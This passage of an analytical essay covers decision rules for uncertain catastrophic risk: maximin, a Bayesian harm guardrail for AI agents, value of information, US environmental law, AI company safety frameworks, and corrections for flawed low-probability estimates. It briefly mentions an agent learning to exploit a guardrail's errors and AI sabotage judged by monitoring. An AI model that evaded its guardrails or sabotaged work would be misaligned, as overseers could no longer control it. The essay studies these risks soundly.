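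Phillips-Robins makes a similar objection about pandemics. No policy can eliminate the worst case, so looking for one that does doesn't help us choose. Phillips-Robins also gives the example of a heart drug that will probably save thousands of lives, but with a 0.001% chance that the trials missed a serious problem affecting millions of people. A regulator who compared only worst outcomes would have to reject it.

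Maximin expected utility avoids both mistakes because it keeps the probabilities. If the hidden problem would harm five million people, the expected number harmed is 50, and it would still be only 500 if the plausible range went ten times higher, so the regulator could approve the drug. But anyone who defends the rule this way can no longer claim that it works without probabilities. As with thresholds, Phillips-Robins would then ask why the regulator doesn't simply do a cost-benefit analysis. The best answer is that it takes less evidence to support a range than an average. A developer might be able to defend 1 in 100 as a ceiling without having any idea how likely the figures below it are.

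### A guardrail for AI systems

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies worst-case reasoning to an AI system's actions. It proposes a guardrail that would estimate the probability that an action causes harm and block the action if the estimate exceeded a set limit. The true probability depends on how the world works, which nobody fully knows, so the guardrail would consider many theories of the world.

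Bengio and colleagues compare these theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows which one. A majority vote could overrule that person. To be safe, the committee could act on the highest probability of harm given by any member whose theory is plausible enough.

A theory's plausibility here is its posterior probability, meaning its probability after the system has taken the data into account. The guardrail ranks the theories from most to least probable. A theory counts as plausible if it has at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and every theory ranked above it. The bound is

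P(harm | true theory) ≤ max over plausible theories i of P(harm | theory i)

With probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk of every action at every step is no higher than the highest risk under any plausible theory, provided that α is smaller than δ times the probability the system gave the true theory at the start. If that starting probability was 1 in 1,000 and the designers want 99% assurance (δ = 0.01), α has to be below 1 in 100,000.

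The bound assumes that the system's list of theories includes the true one and gives it a starting probability above zero. It also requires a yes-or-no definition of harm and correctly calculated posteriors. The observations don't have to be independent. If they are independent and come from one fixed distribution, the guardrail eventually needs only one cautious theory, the one with the highest product of posterior probability and harm probability. Bengio and colleagues don't calculate how much data that takes.

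The guardrail's risk estimate depends heavily on α. Suppose four theories have posteriors of 60%, 30%, 8% and 2%. Under them, an action has a 0.1%, 0.1%, 5% and 40% chance of causing harm, respectively. If α is 10%, only the first two theories count as plausible, and the estimate is 0.1%. If α is 5%, the third theory also counts, and the estimate is 5%. If α is 1%, all four count, and the estimate is 40%. Averaging the four harm probabilities, weighted by the posteriors, would give 1.3%, so a guardrail with a high α can be less cautious than averaging.

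Bengio and colleagues also tested the guardrail in a simulated gambling game and saw the same pattern. An agent chose among ten levers for up to 25 turns, and an unusually high payout made the machine explode, killing the agent. With α near zero, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α near 1, it blocked little and the agent often died. At values in between, the guardrail performed much like one that averaged over the theories. The test therefore gives no clear reason to prefer using the worst plausible theory to averaging.

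Bengio and colleagues left several problems to later work. Designers would need a way to limit overcaution, since even a very large dataset may be consistent with a theory that wrongly predicts harm from harmless actions. They would also need to approximate the posteriors quickly and stop the agent from learning to exploit errors in the approximations.

### The edge of the range

Under maximin, only the top of the range determines what the programme is worth. Suppose a new adviser persuades the developer that there is a 1% chance that the accident's true probability lies between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10. If the developer averages over its beliefs as before, the most it should pay for the programme rises from $5.4 billion to $7.3 billion. Under maximin, it rises from $50 billion to $500 billion. If the developer instead decides that the adviser's view is too implausible to include, the maximin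 figure stays at $50 billion.

More evidence may not settle where the edge of the plausible range belongs. The forum essay *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* argues that another year without an AI catastrophe is about equally likely under theories that predict eventual disaster and theories that predict safety, so it barely changes their relative odds. People with different theories may even draw opposite conclusions from the same event. If an AI model discovers many unknown security flaws, one person may think its abilities are growing faster than people can control them, while another may expect the news to make governments regulate in time.

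The essay overstates its case when it claims a thousand safe years wouldn't help. A theory that gives catastrophe a 10% chance every year would lose credibility with each quiet year. The claim does hold for theories in which disaster strikes only after AI passes a level of ability it hasn't yet reached. Such a theory could also make a guardrail like Bengio's block harmless actions for a very long time. The essay proposes that rival camps agree in advance on warning signs and on whether each would raise or lower their estimates.

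### Catastrophes on both sides

Caution is hardest to apply when every option could lead to disaster. Research on dangerous pathogens might help stop the next pandemic or start it, as Phillips-Robins points out, and AI might cure the worst diseases or destroy humanity. Sunstein argues in *The Paralyzing Principle* that taking precautions against every risk would rule out every option, including doing nothing.

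Maximin avoids this paralysis because it ranks the options even when all of them are dangerous. But the option it ranks first may not look cautious. Suppose the safety programme would delay the release of a model that might have helped to stop an epidemic in the meantime. The developer's best guess is a 1 in 100,000 chance that the delay leads to a million deaths, but the plausible range again reaches 1 in 100. On the best guesses, the programme is still worth buying, since it saves $500 million and costs $300 million, counting the risk from delay. In the worst case, the expected loss is about $150 billion with the programme and $100 billion without it, so a developer following maximin would not buy it.

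Bostrom's 2026 paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* raises the same problem on a larger scale. According to *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, Bostrom compares building superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". On this view, everyone alive today will die if nothing changes, so even a high risk of catastrophe might be worth taking for a chance of much longer lives. Bostrom considers probabilities of catastrophe from 1% to 99% without committing to one. Yudkowsky replied with a parable in which superintelligence is an approaching asteroid and the hope of immortality resembles cult reasoning.

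Invented figures show how much the decision depends on the rule. Suppose people now alive have 40 years left on average, and superintelligence would either give them 1,000 years or kill them immediately. If the risk of disaster is somewhere between 1% and 99%, building it gives them an expected 10 years in the worst case, so under maximin they should not build it. If the top of the range were 95%, they could expect at least 50 years, and under maximin they should build it. Minimax regret favours building even with the full range, because they would lose at most 30 expected years by building but could lose 950 by not building. These figures leave out future generations. Counting them would make a disaster far worse and could reverse the result.

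Sunstein doesn't think any simple rule can settle the hardest cases. He also warns that a society could spend so much on one possible catastrophe that it had nothing left for very bad harms with a 90% chance of happening. Officials could partly avoid this by applying maximin to their whole budget rather than to each danger separately, because the worst case would then include the harms they left unaddressed.

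## Letting the size of the harm decide how closely to look

The developer in the release example could try to find out more about the accident before deciding whether to buy the safety programme. On the fifth view, the possible death of a million people is reason enough to investigate, even though nobody knows whether the chance is 1 in 100 or 1 in a million. The developer would still need a rule for deciding about the programme afterwards, so this view supplements the others.

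### Big bang, low bar

Price calls the principle "big bang, low bar". The worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price hopes the slogan will become as familiar to scientists and policymakers as "correlation is not causation".

Price was responding to an editorial in the journal *Nature*, which had urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. He doesn't take a side on how large the risk is. He objects that the editors dismissed the warnings of leading AI researchers without comparable expertise. Wrongly dismissing such a warning could lead to billions of deaths, so he thinks dismissing it requires a much stronger case than examining it does.

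Price draws on the philosopher Heather Douglas, who argues that people who might be wrong should consider what their mistake would cost. Emergency departments admit many patients who turn out to be healthy, because missing a heart attack is so dangerous. Criminal courts let some guilty people go free, because convicting an innocent person is worse. A doctor and a jury could be equally unsure and still be right to lean in opposite directions. In numbers, it makes sense to treat a warning as true when its probability is higher than

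cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed danger)

If missing a heart attack is 99 times as bad as admitting a healthy patient, a doctor should admit anyone whose chance of having a heart attack is above 1%. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as freeing a guilty one, a jury should convict only when it is more than about 91% sure of guilt.

Douglas thinks scientists, like everyone else, should consider the consequences of their errors. Applied carelessly, this advice could lead people to count the harm twice. Suppose an adviser raises an estimate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 because the accident would be terrible, and the developer then multiplies the new figure by a loss of $10 trillion. The harm has now affected both the probability and the loss. The size of the harm is a good reason for the adviser to gather more evidence before calling the risk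 negligible, but it isn't evidence that the accident is more likely.

### Looking and acting

Price puts the burden of proof on people who dismiss a catastrophic risk, while Narayanan and Kapoor put it on governments that want to restrict people because of one. These positions conflict only if taking a risk seriously means restricting somebody. A government can pay to study the risk without requiring anything of the developer. If it makes the developer pay for the study or delay the release, Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies, though this imposes less on the developer than a ban would.

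Phillips-Robins also separates the choice of which risks an agency examines from the choice of policy. To get catastrophic risks onto the agenda, Phillips-Robins proposed that each agency keep a register of the catastrophic risks in its field and never drop one just because its probability is below an arbitrary threshold. Each agency would also send the White House a yearly plan with experts' estimates, the uncertainties and possible responses. An agency could do all this and still decide, after a cost-benefit analysis, not to regulate.

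Professional risk managers work in a similar order. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) describes a standard process in which a company identifies its risks, analyses their causes and likelihood, and only then judges whether they are acceptable.

Price doesn't always separate deciding which risks to examine from deciding which to act on. He suggests the accident rate of commercial aviation, about one serious accident per 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the whole species. If the limit falls in proportion to the number of deaths, going from 150 people on a plane to eight billion people lowers it to about 1 in 500 trillion. No test could show that a risk was that small, so a developer that had to meet this limit could never release anything. Letting the size of the harm set the threshold is much easier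 to accept as a rule about which risks to examine than as a limit on which risks to take.

Even then, letting the size of the harm decide how closely to look seems to justify endless inquiry, because anyone can think up another way for a million people to die, and each would deserve a study. A company might also keep commissioning research to put off an expensive decision. Price's answer is to listen to people with relevant expertise, which helps in choosing among warnings but not in deciding when a risk has been studied enough.

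### What a study is worth

A study is worth paying for only if its results could change a decision. The value of information is how much better a result a decision-maker can expect by learning something first than by deciding now.

Suppose the developer thinks there is a 90% chance that the true risk of the accident is 1 in a million and a 10% chance that it is 1 in 1,000. The average is about 1 in 9,900, close to its original best guess. The safety programme still costs $200 million and halves the risk:

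| True risk | Chance that this is the true risk | What the programme saves | Gain after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 90% | $5 million | −$195 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | $5 billion | $4.8 billion |

If the developer decides now, it should buy the programme, for an expected gain of about $305 million. If a study revealed the true risk first, the developer would buy the programme only if the risk were 1 in 1,000, which has a 10% chance. With the study, its expected gain would be 10% of $4.8 billion, or $480 million. The study is therefore worth the difference, about $175 million, and the developer should commission it if it costs less than that.

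All of this value comes from the 90% chance that the developer would avoid wasting $195 million. It was going to buy the programme anyway, so the study can only show that it doesn't need to. With a more expensive programme, the study becomes valuable because it might reveal a danger that the developer would otherwise have accepted:

| Price of the programme | Decision without the study | Decision with the study | Value of the study |
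|---|---|---|---|
| $4 million | Buy | Buy, whatever the study finds | Nothing |
| $200 million | Buy | Buy only if the risk is 1 in 1,000 | $175 million |
| $1 billion | Skip | Buy only if the risk is 1 in 1,000 | $400 million |
| $6 billion | Skip | Skip, whatever the study finds | Nothing |

Real studies can be wrong. If the study gives the right answer 90% of the time, whichever risk is the true one, its value falls to about $110 million. At 80% it is worth about $44 million, and at 70% it is worth nothing, because the developer would still have enough doubt to buy the programme even after a reassuring result.

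The same reasoning limits how many studies the developer should commission. Suppose a study that is right 90% of the time finds that the risk is 1 in a million. A second, independent study of the same quality would be worth about $33 million, because the developer would buy the programme if the result were alarming. If the second study is also reassuring, a third one on its own would be worth nothing, because a single alarming result could no longer change the decision.

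The calculation also shows why the threshold for studying a risk should be lower than the threshold for acting on it. Without a study, the developer should buy the programme only if it thinks there is at least a 4% chance that the risk is 1 in 1,000. But a $2 million study that would reveal the true risk is worth commissioning even if that chance is only 1 in 2,400. If the accident could kill ten million people instead of one million, the threshold for the study would fall about tenfold, to 1 in 25,000, as Price's principle implies.

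Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the 90% and the 10% are themselves feelings expressed as numbers, but the developer doesn't need to know them precisely. The $2 million study is worth buying if the chance of the higher risk is anywhere between 1 in 2,400 and about 99%, so people who disagree strongly about how likely the accident is could still agree to study it. It is less certain that such a study exists. By August 2026, Anthropic's most concrete tests had stopped registering gains in capability, and a test that gives the same result whether or not a model is dangerous is worthless by this calculation. For many invented disasters, too, nobody can describe an affordable study that would make them look more or less likely.

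### The American rule on improbable catastrophes

From 1986 to 2025, American federal agencies had to examine some catastrophes even if they were improbable. The Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, set this rule in its regulations under the National Environmental Policy Act. That law requires agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them.

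The original version, issued in 1978 as section 1502.22 of the regulations, required an agency to obtain any missing information that was essential to its choice, unless the cost was exorbitant. If the agency couldn't get the information and wanted to go ahead, it had to weigh the need for the project against the possible harm, publish a worst-case analysis, and give some indication of how probable the worst case was.

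An appeals court first interpreted this requirement in *Sierra Club v. Sigler* (1983), a dispute over bringing supertankers into Galveston Bay in Texas. The judges held that the Army Corps of Engineers had to analyse the spill of a tanker's entire cargo. Two years later, in *Friends of Endangered Species v. Jantzen*, another appeals court excused an agency from a worst-case analysis because it already had the information it needed. The duty thus applied when an agency lacked information it needed, even if the harm was improbable.

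In 1983, the Council on Environmental Quality proposed guidance under which agencies would have to do a worst-case analysis only if the harm passed an initial threshold of probability. Some commenters objected that this would weaken the study of improbable but severe harms, and the Council withdrew the proposal the next year. It then decided to drop worst-case analysis altogether. When it announced the final change, the Council (1986) complained that the requirement could "breed endless hypothesis and speculation". *The influence of incomplete or unavailable information on environmental impact assessment* reports that agencies had also found the analysis technically difficult.

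Under the new version, an agency that couldn't obtain the missing information had to do four things:

- state that the information was missing
- explain why it mattered
- summarise the credible scientific evidence
- evaluate the possible effects with methods that scientists generally accept

Catastrophic effects counted even if their probability was low, as long as the analysis was supported by credible scientific evidence, was "not based on pure conjecture" and stayed within the "rule of reason". The phrase "rule of reason" comes from earlier court decisions, which had excused agencies from discussing remote and highly speculative consequences.

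Missing information still triggered the duty. The credibility test only determined which evidence an agency had to use, including minority views with scientific support. Some commenters wanted agencies to state how probable each effect was. The Council declined to require this, though it encouraged agencies to include probabilities that were relatively reliable. It also postponed the weighing of risks and benefits until the study was complete. An agency therefore had to investigate, but could then approve, delay or cancel the project. The Supreme Court accepted the change in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989) and held that the law itself didn't require a worst-case analysis.

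If an agency applied this rule to the accident in the release example, people would probably disagree most about the credibility test. Laboratory tests of what the model can do would probably pass it. The steps from those capabilities to a million deaths depend heavily on judgement, and a sceptic could call them conjecture. Still, people whose probability estimates differ by a factor of ten thousand might agree that the evidence deserves examination, so credibility may be easier to settle than probability.

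The rule didn't make the effort depend on the stakes, as a value-of-information calculation would. The Council told agencies to judge whether the cost of obtaining information was exorbitant given their programme's overall needs, and not to weigh that cost against the severity of the harm. Read literally, this means a $20 million study could be exorbitant for a small agency even if a million lives were at risk.

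The rule is no longer in force. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the 1977 order on which the Council had based its power to bind other agencies. An appeals court had already held in 2024 that the Council lacked this power, according to the law firm Venable's *CEQ Formally Rescinds Its NEPA Implementing Regulations* (2026). In spring 2025 the Council removed all its regulations, including the clause on improbable catastrophes, by then section 1502.21(d). It confirmed the decision in *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026). The Council's stated reason was that it lacked authority, so the repeal is not evidence that the clause worked badly.

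Agencies must still consider the environmental effects of their decisions, but each now follows its own procedures, and no regulation requires all of them to count an improbable catastrophe among those effects. In May 2025, the Supreme Court told lower courts to defer substantially to agencies' environmental reviews, so an agency that leaves out such a catastrophe is probably harder to challenge than before.

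### What triggers scrutiny of AI systems

Most AI companies' safety frameworks are triggered by what a model can do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, lists four "capability or usage thresholds". A model crosses one of them if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. This ability is on the list because the harm would be so severe. Developers consider probability later, when they have to argue that their safeguards keep users from becoming significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

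Eleven other companies have adopted similar frameworks, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research centre on AI governance. Governments use a wider variety of triggers. Britain's National Security Risk Assessment excludes risks that officials consider less likely than 1 in 100,000 a year, as well as emerging risks more than two years away, as Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. The table compares this with the main company frameworks, the European Union's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, and SB 53, the Californian law on frontier AI:

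| Framework or law | What triggers scrutiny | What happens if the probability is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | A capability or use with catastrophic potential | The company still assesses the risk, and may do so in words |
| OpenAI's framework (April 2025 version) | A capability that could plausibly lead to severe new harm | The required safeguards depend on the level of capability |
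| Google DeepMind's framework (September 2025 version) | A model approaching a "critical capability level" | The response depends on the level of capability |
| EU Code of Practice | Certain kinds of severe harm, for the most advanced models | The developer must still estimate probability and severity, but may do so in words |
| California's SB 53 | The amount of computation used to train the model | The developer follows its own published method and needn't give a figure |
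| Britain's risk assessment | Probability and how soon the risk could arise | Officials still have to put a likelihood on the risk to rank it |

People can measure capability and computation, at least roughly, without first agreeing on the chance of a catastrophe. Mengesha and colleagues compare capability thresholds to tripwires, which partly free developers from having to predict. In the British approach, however, an unfamiliar risk can drop out before anyone has studied it enough to know whether it belongs below the cut-off.

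As Jackson and colleagues warned, however, a measurement of capability doesn't show how large the risk is. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) object that companies often stop at measuring capability. They want developers to trace the steps from a capability to a harm and estimate the likelihood and severity of each scenario, so that regulators can compare the results with a limit set in advance. Their criticism is strongest when a company uses capability tests to justify a release. If the tests only determine which models get a closer look, the missing analysis matters less, because it can be done during the closer look.

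Mengesha and colleagues suggest that governments examine their own readiness, which lets them prepare for a catastrophe without estimating how likely it is. For each of a wide range of AI disasters, officials would ask who would notice it, who would be in charge and what legal powers they would need. In a small pilot, the researchers rated 13 of 65 capabilities a government might need. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every decision rule they tried, but the ranking means little with so few ratings.

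### When a company can't rule out a danger

Anthropic has several times had to decide what to do about a model that it couldn't show to be either dangerous or safe. In May 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3, against misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company hadn't established that the model was capable enough to need them, but it could no longer rule this out, as it had for earlier models.

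In Douglas's terms, Anthropic risked a false alarm to avoid missing a danger. The safeguards included filters that block dangerous requests and tighter security against theft of the model. The filters also stop some harmless questions, but the company could still release the model. Being unable to rule out danger is a much weaker reason for a step as drastic as abandoning a model, because developers can rarely rule out anything completely.

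Anthropic applies similar reasoning to single requests in its January 2026 constitution for Claude, which describes how the model should behave. Anthropic asks Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send a particular message. Some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should refuse them even if only one user in a thousand, or one in a million, could use the answer to harm others. Other tasks are acceptable even if most people asking mean harm, because they could do little damage.

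Expected harm is a reason to refuse in extreme cases. If one user in a million would use an answer to kill a million people, each answer causes one death on average. But this is a rule for how to act, and refusing denies help to the other 999,999 users. Refusing is reasonable only if the harm could be that large and the answer would make a real difference to the attacker.

In another case, Anthropic looked more closely because it was uncertain. Its policy at the time required a written case about the risks from misaligned goals once a model could fully automate entry-level AI research. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't reached that point, but said that this was becoming harder to rule out and took more subjective judgement than the company would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. Under the current policy, the examination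 similarly becomes more thorough as the danger grows. When sabotage by an AI system is "merely plausible", a developer can make a fairly simple case based on the limits of the system's abilities. As the danger becomes harder to rule out, the developer needs evidence from monitoring, tests and internal controls.

Applying a capability threshold still requires prediction. Under Anthropic's current policy, a model crosses the threshold for automated research if the company observes or expects AI to double the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing on November 10, 2026, that it had met this threshold because of what it expected from future models. A day earlier, the company had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

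Crossing a threshold for scrutiny doesn't mean the risk is high. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the early warning threshold. These findings are consistent if the threshold is a signal to look more closely.

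Anthropic is now more firmly committed, in some ways, to examining the risks from its models, but less firmly committed to reducing them. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, giving the risk that remains after safeguards and explaining whether the benefits justify it. But its earlier policy committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Since February 2026, it has distinguished between its own plans and the measures it recommends for the whole industry, which it says it can't promise to follow alone. It argues that if one careful company stopped while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace. GovAI thinks being honest about such constraints is better than keeping commitments that the company wouldn't follow in practice.

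This arrangement gives the public more information, but Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy still make the final decision on whether an assessment is adequate. Price thinks hospital managers shouldn't be able to overrule their consultants on critical care. In 1986, managers at NASA and one of its contractors overruled the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger*. An outside review is compulsory only if the trust that helps oversee Anthropic asks for one, or if the company both has a model that crosses the automated-research threshold and removes so much from the public report that readers can't judge its conclusions.

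Anthropic has since gone further than its policy required. At the end of November 2026, it paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safeguards could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed laws in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and would place independent evaluators inside AI companies. Such laws would extend the duty to look for risks to every leading developer, including those that would prefer not to look.

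## How often the reasoning behind a low estimate is wrong

Suppose the developer in the release example commissions a study of the accident, and the researchers calculate a probability of 1 in a billion. They might have made a mistake, and the chance that they did is surely higher than 1 in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that anyone who uses such a figure should allow for this. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the researchers' argument is sound, then

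P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The researchers have estimated only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if their argument is sound. Readers have to supply the other terms themselves. In Ord and colleagues' example, the argument looks solid and has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. Even if it is flawed, catastrophe remains unlikely, at 1 in 1,000. The total is

(1 in a billion × 0.999) + (1 in 1,000 × 1 in 1,000) ≈ 1 in a million

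This is a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. If the researchers had concluded that the catastrophe was impossible, the answer would still be about 1 in a million.

For the developer, the correction raises the expected loss from $10,000 to $10 million, which is still too little to justify a $200 million safety programme. But a regulator that ignores probabilities below 1 in 10 million would ignore the uncorrected risk and have to consider the corrected one.

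### Which estimates the correction changes

It may seem that doubt about an argument should be as likely to lower the estimate as to raise it. Ord and colleagues accept this for estimates in general. The formula can be rearranged to show which way the estimate moves:

change in the estimate = P(not A) × [P(X | not A) − P(X | A)]

The correction pulls the estimate towards P(X | not A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. When the reported probability is extremely low, almost any value of P(X | not A) is higher, so the estimate rises. When the reported probability is close to 100%, almost any value is lower, so the estimate falls. The table uses Ord and colleagues' figures of 1 in 1,000 for both unknown terms:

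| Probability if the argument is sound | Probability after allowing for a flaw |
|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | About 1 in 500,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 9,900 |
| 10% | 9.99% |
| 99.9999999% | 99.9% |

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw in the reasoning can move an estimate by at most a tenth of a percentage point. That hardly changes a middling estimate such as 10%, but it could raise an estimate of 1 in a billion to as much as about 1 in 1,000.

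People who are nearly certain of an AI catastrophe should make the same correction. Suppose someone's argument implies a 99% chance of extinction but has a 20% chance of being flawed, and they would estimate 5% without the argument. Their estimate should be about 80%. Price asks those who dismiss the risk whether they have realistically estimated the chance that they are wrong.

### Theory, model and calculation

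To estimate P(A), Ord and colleagues divide an argument into three parts. In predicting whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, the theory is Newton's or Einstein's account of gravity. The model applies the theory to particular bodies with measured positions and speeds, and leaves out whatever the modeller thinks unimportant. The calculation gets a number out of the model. The argument is sound only if the theory (T) and the model (M) are adequate for the purpose and the calculation (C) is correct:

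P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

Ord and colleagues give numerical error rates only for calculations. Hospital staff get the dose of a drug wrong about 1–2% of the time, even though a patient's life may depend on it. Risk analysts are probably better at arithmetic and have more time to check it, so Ord and colleagues suggest an error rate of 1 in 1,000 for each simple calculation. But one check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in about 11% of the statistical results, mostly from rounding and copying.

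For models and theories, they give historical cases rather than error rates. In 1954, American weapons designers expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The designers understood the relevant physics, so the error was in their model. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old failed because of the theory behind it, since nobody in his day knew that radioactive decay heats the planet.

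Retractions give a rough error rate for whole arguments. Journals in a large biomedical database retracted about 6 papers in 100,000. A statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the best ones. Ord and colleagues treat this as a lower limit on the rate of serious flaws, because many flawed papers are never retracted. However, biomedicine may be more prone to error than physics, and a seriously flawed paper can still have a true conclusion.

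### The Large Hadron Collider

Ord and colleagues tested their method on the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the particle accelerator at the CERN laboratory near Geneva. Critics feared that it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, recounts how the case for its safety changed:

- In 1999, physicists gave an assurance that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two years later, two teams showed that under certain assumptions the LHC could.
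- In 2003, a CERN group concluded that any black holes would quickly evaporate through Hawking radiation, which nobody had confirmed by experiment. The next year, a pioneer of the theory questioned it.
- In 2008, the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano published a new argument that didn't depend on evaporation alone.

Johnson thinks this history could suggest that the physicists were defending a conclusion they had already reached. John Ellis, a CERN theorist who worked on one of the safety reports, said in 2010 that the reviews were a "foregone conclusion" because the answer always came back to cosmic rays, which have been causing similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years. If that argument is sound, the failure of the others hardly matters. But few experts could check it impartially. All five members of CERN's safety group worked in its theory division,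 and by CERN's count half the world's particle physicists come there for their research.

The cosmic-ray argument had also needed repair. Before the American collider RHIC opened, a study put the chance that it would create a dangerous strangelet at less than 2 in a billion per year of operation. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the study. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of a flaw in the study would be 0.3%, more than a million times the reported risk. RHIC had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the reasoning. The Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be here to notice if it had been destroyed.

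Giddings and Mangano's 2008 argument is stronger because it has three layers. First, several physical theories imply that small black holes decay. Second, if they don't decay, they probably couldn't lose their electric charge, so the ones made by cosmic rays would have been as dangerous as any made at CERN. Third, if stable black holes could lose their charge, they would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

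A second argument helps because the low estimate is left unsupported only if both arguments are flawed. Suppose two independent arguments each give a probability of 1 in a billion and each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. The chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million, and the corrected estimate drops from 1 in a million to about 2 in a billion. Much of this gain disappears if the arguments could share a mistake. A 1 in 10,000 chance of a shared mistake raises the estimate to about 1 in 10 million. Giddings and Mangano wrote all three layers themselves, so the layers may share mistakes.

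### The least certain term

The most serious objection to the formula is that P(X | not A) is itself a guess. Ord and colleagues agree that it is the hardest term to estimate. For the LHC, they start with an illustrative limit of 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion lives at stake, the chance of disaster would have to be below about 1 in 6.5 million. If the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, P(X | not A) would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume a probability that low without a substantive argument, and concluded that the safety report shouldn't be the final assessment of the risk.

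The 0.15% figure may not be too low. A flaw in a safety argument removes a reason for confidence but doesn't create a danger. When Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the cosmic-ray argument, they put the risk from accelerators below 1 in a trillion per year, which was lower than RHIC's original figure. Sometimes P(X | not A) is clearly tiny. For example, a particular lottery ticket is still very unlikely to win even if someone has miscalculated the odds.

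A reasonable choice for P(X | not A) is whatever the reader would have believed without the argument. This rule is imperfect, because discovering a mistake may itself reveal a danger, but it ties the guess to something the reader has already thought about. For the developer, one candidate is the mean of its plausible range, 1 in 920. Suppose a new study puts the accident at 1 in a million. On that figure alone, the developer should skip the safety programme, because the break-even probability is 1 in 25,000. The table shows how likely a flaw in the study would have to be for the programme to be worth buying after all:

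| Probability of the accident if the study is flawed | Chance of a flaw at which the programme breaks even |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 39% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.39% |

The developer therefore doesn't need an exact value for either unknown. If it would have estimated the risk at about 1 in 1,000 without the study, it only has to judge whether the chance that the study is flawed is above or below about 4%.

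Ord and colleagues also apply their argument to itself. If there were a 90% chance that readers should take reported probabilities at face value, the 1 in a billion in their example would still rise to about 1 in 10 million. Readers can therefore doubt the method and still raise the estimate substantially, but the size of the increase depends on the 1 in 1,000 that they chose for P(X | not A). If that were 1 in a million, even the full correction would raise the estimate to only 2 in a billion.

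### The Space Shuttle

NASA flew the Space Shuttle 135 times and lost two vehicles with their crews, *Challenger* in 1986 and *Columbia* in 2003, or about one loss in 68 flights. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the *Challenger* accident, found that NASA's managers put the risk at about 1 in 100,000 per flight and its working engineers at about 1 in 100. He pointed out in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that the managers' figure meant NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. The chance of losing two or more in 135 flights would have been about 1 in a million on the managers' figure and 39% on the engineers'.

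A reader who applied Ord and colleagues' correction to the managers' figure could still have been badly wrong. Earlier solid-fuel rockets had failed about once in 25 flights, which is a reasonable value for P(X | not A). If the reader had assumed a 1 in 1,000 chance that the managers' reasoning was flawed, the corrected risk would have been about 1 in 20,000. Reaching 1 in 68 would have required assuming a 37% chance of a flaw.

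Feynman's account shows why such deep distrust would have been justified. On an earlier flight, hot gas had eroded one of the rubber O-rings that sealed the booster rockets to a depth of a third of its radius. Because tests suggested that a ring would fail only when cut three times as deep, officials claimed a "safety factor of three". But the designers had never meant the rings to erode, so any erosion meant something was wrong. Officials also predicted the erosion from a curve fitted to past data, though some of the measured erosion was twice what the curve predicted. In Ord and colleagues' terms, this was a failure of the model, and checking the arithmetic wouldn't have revealed it.

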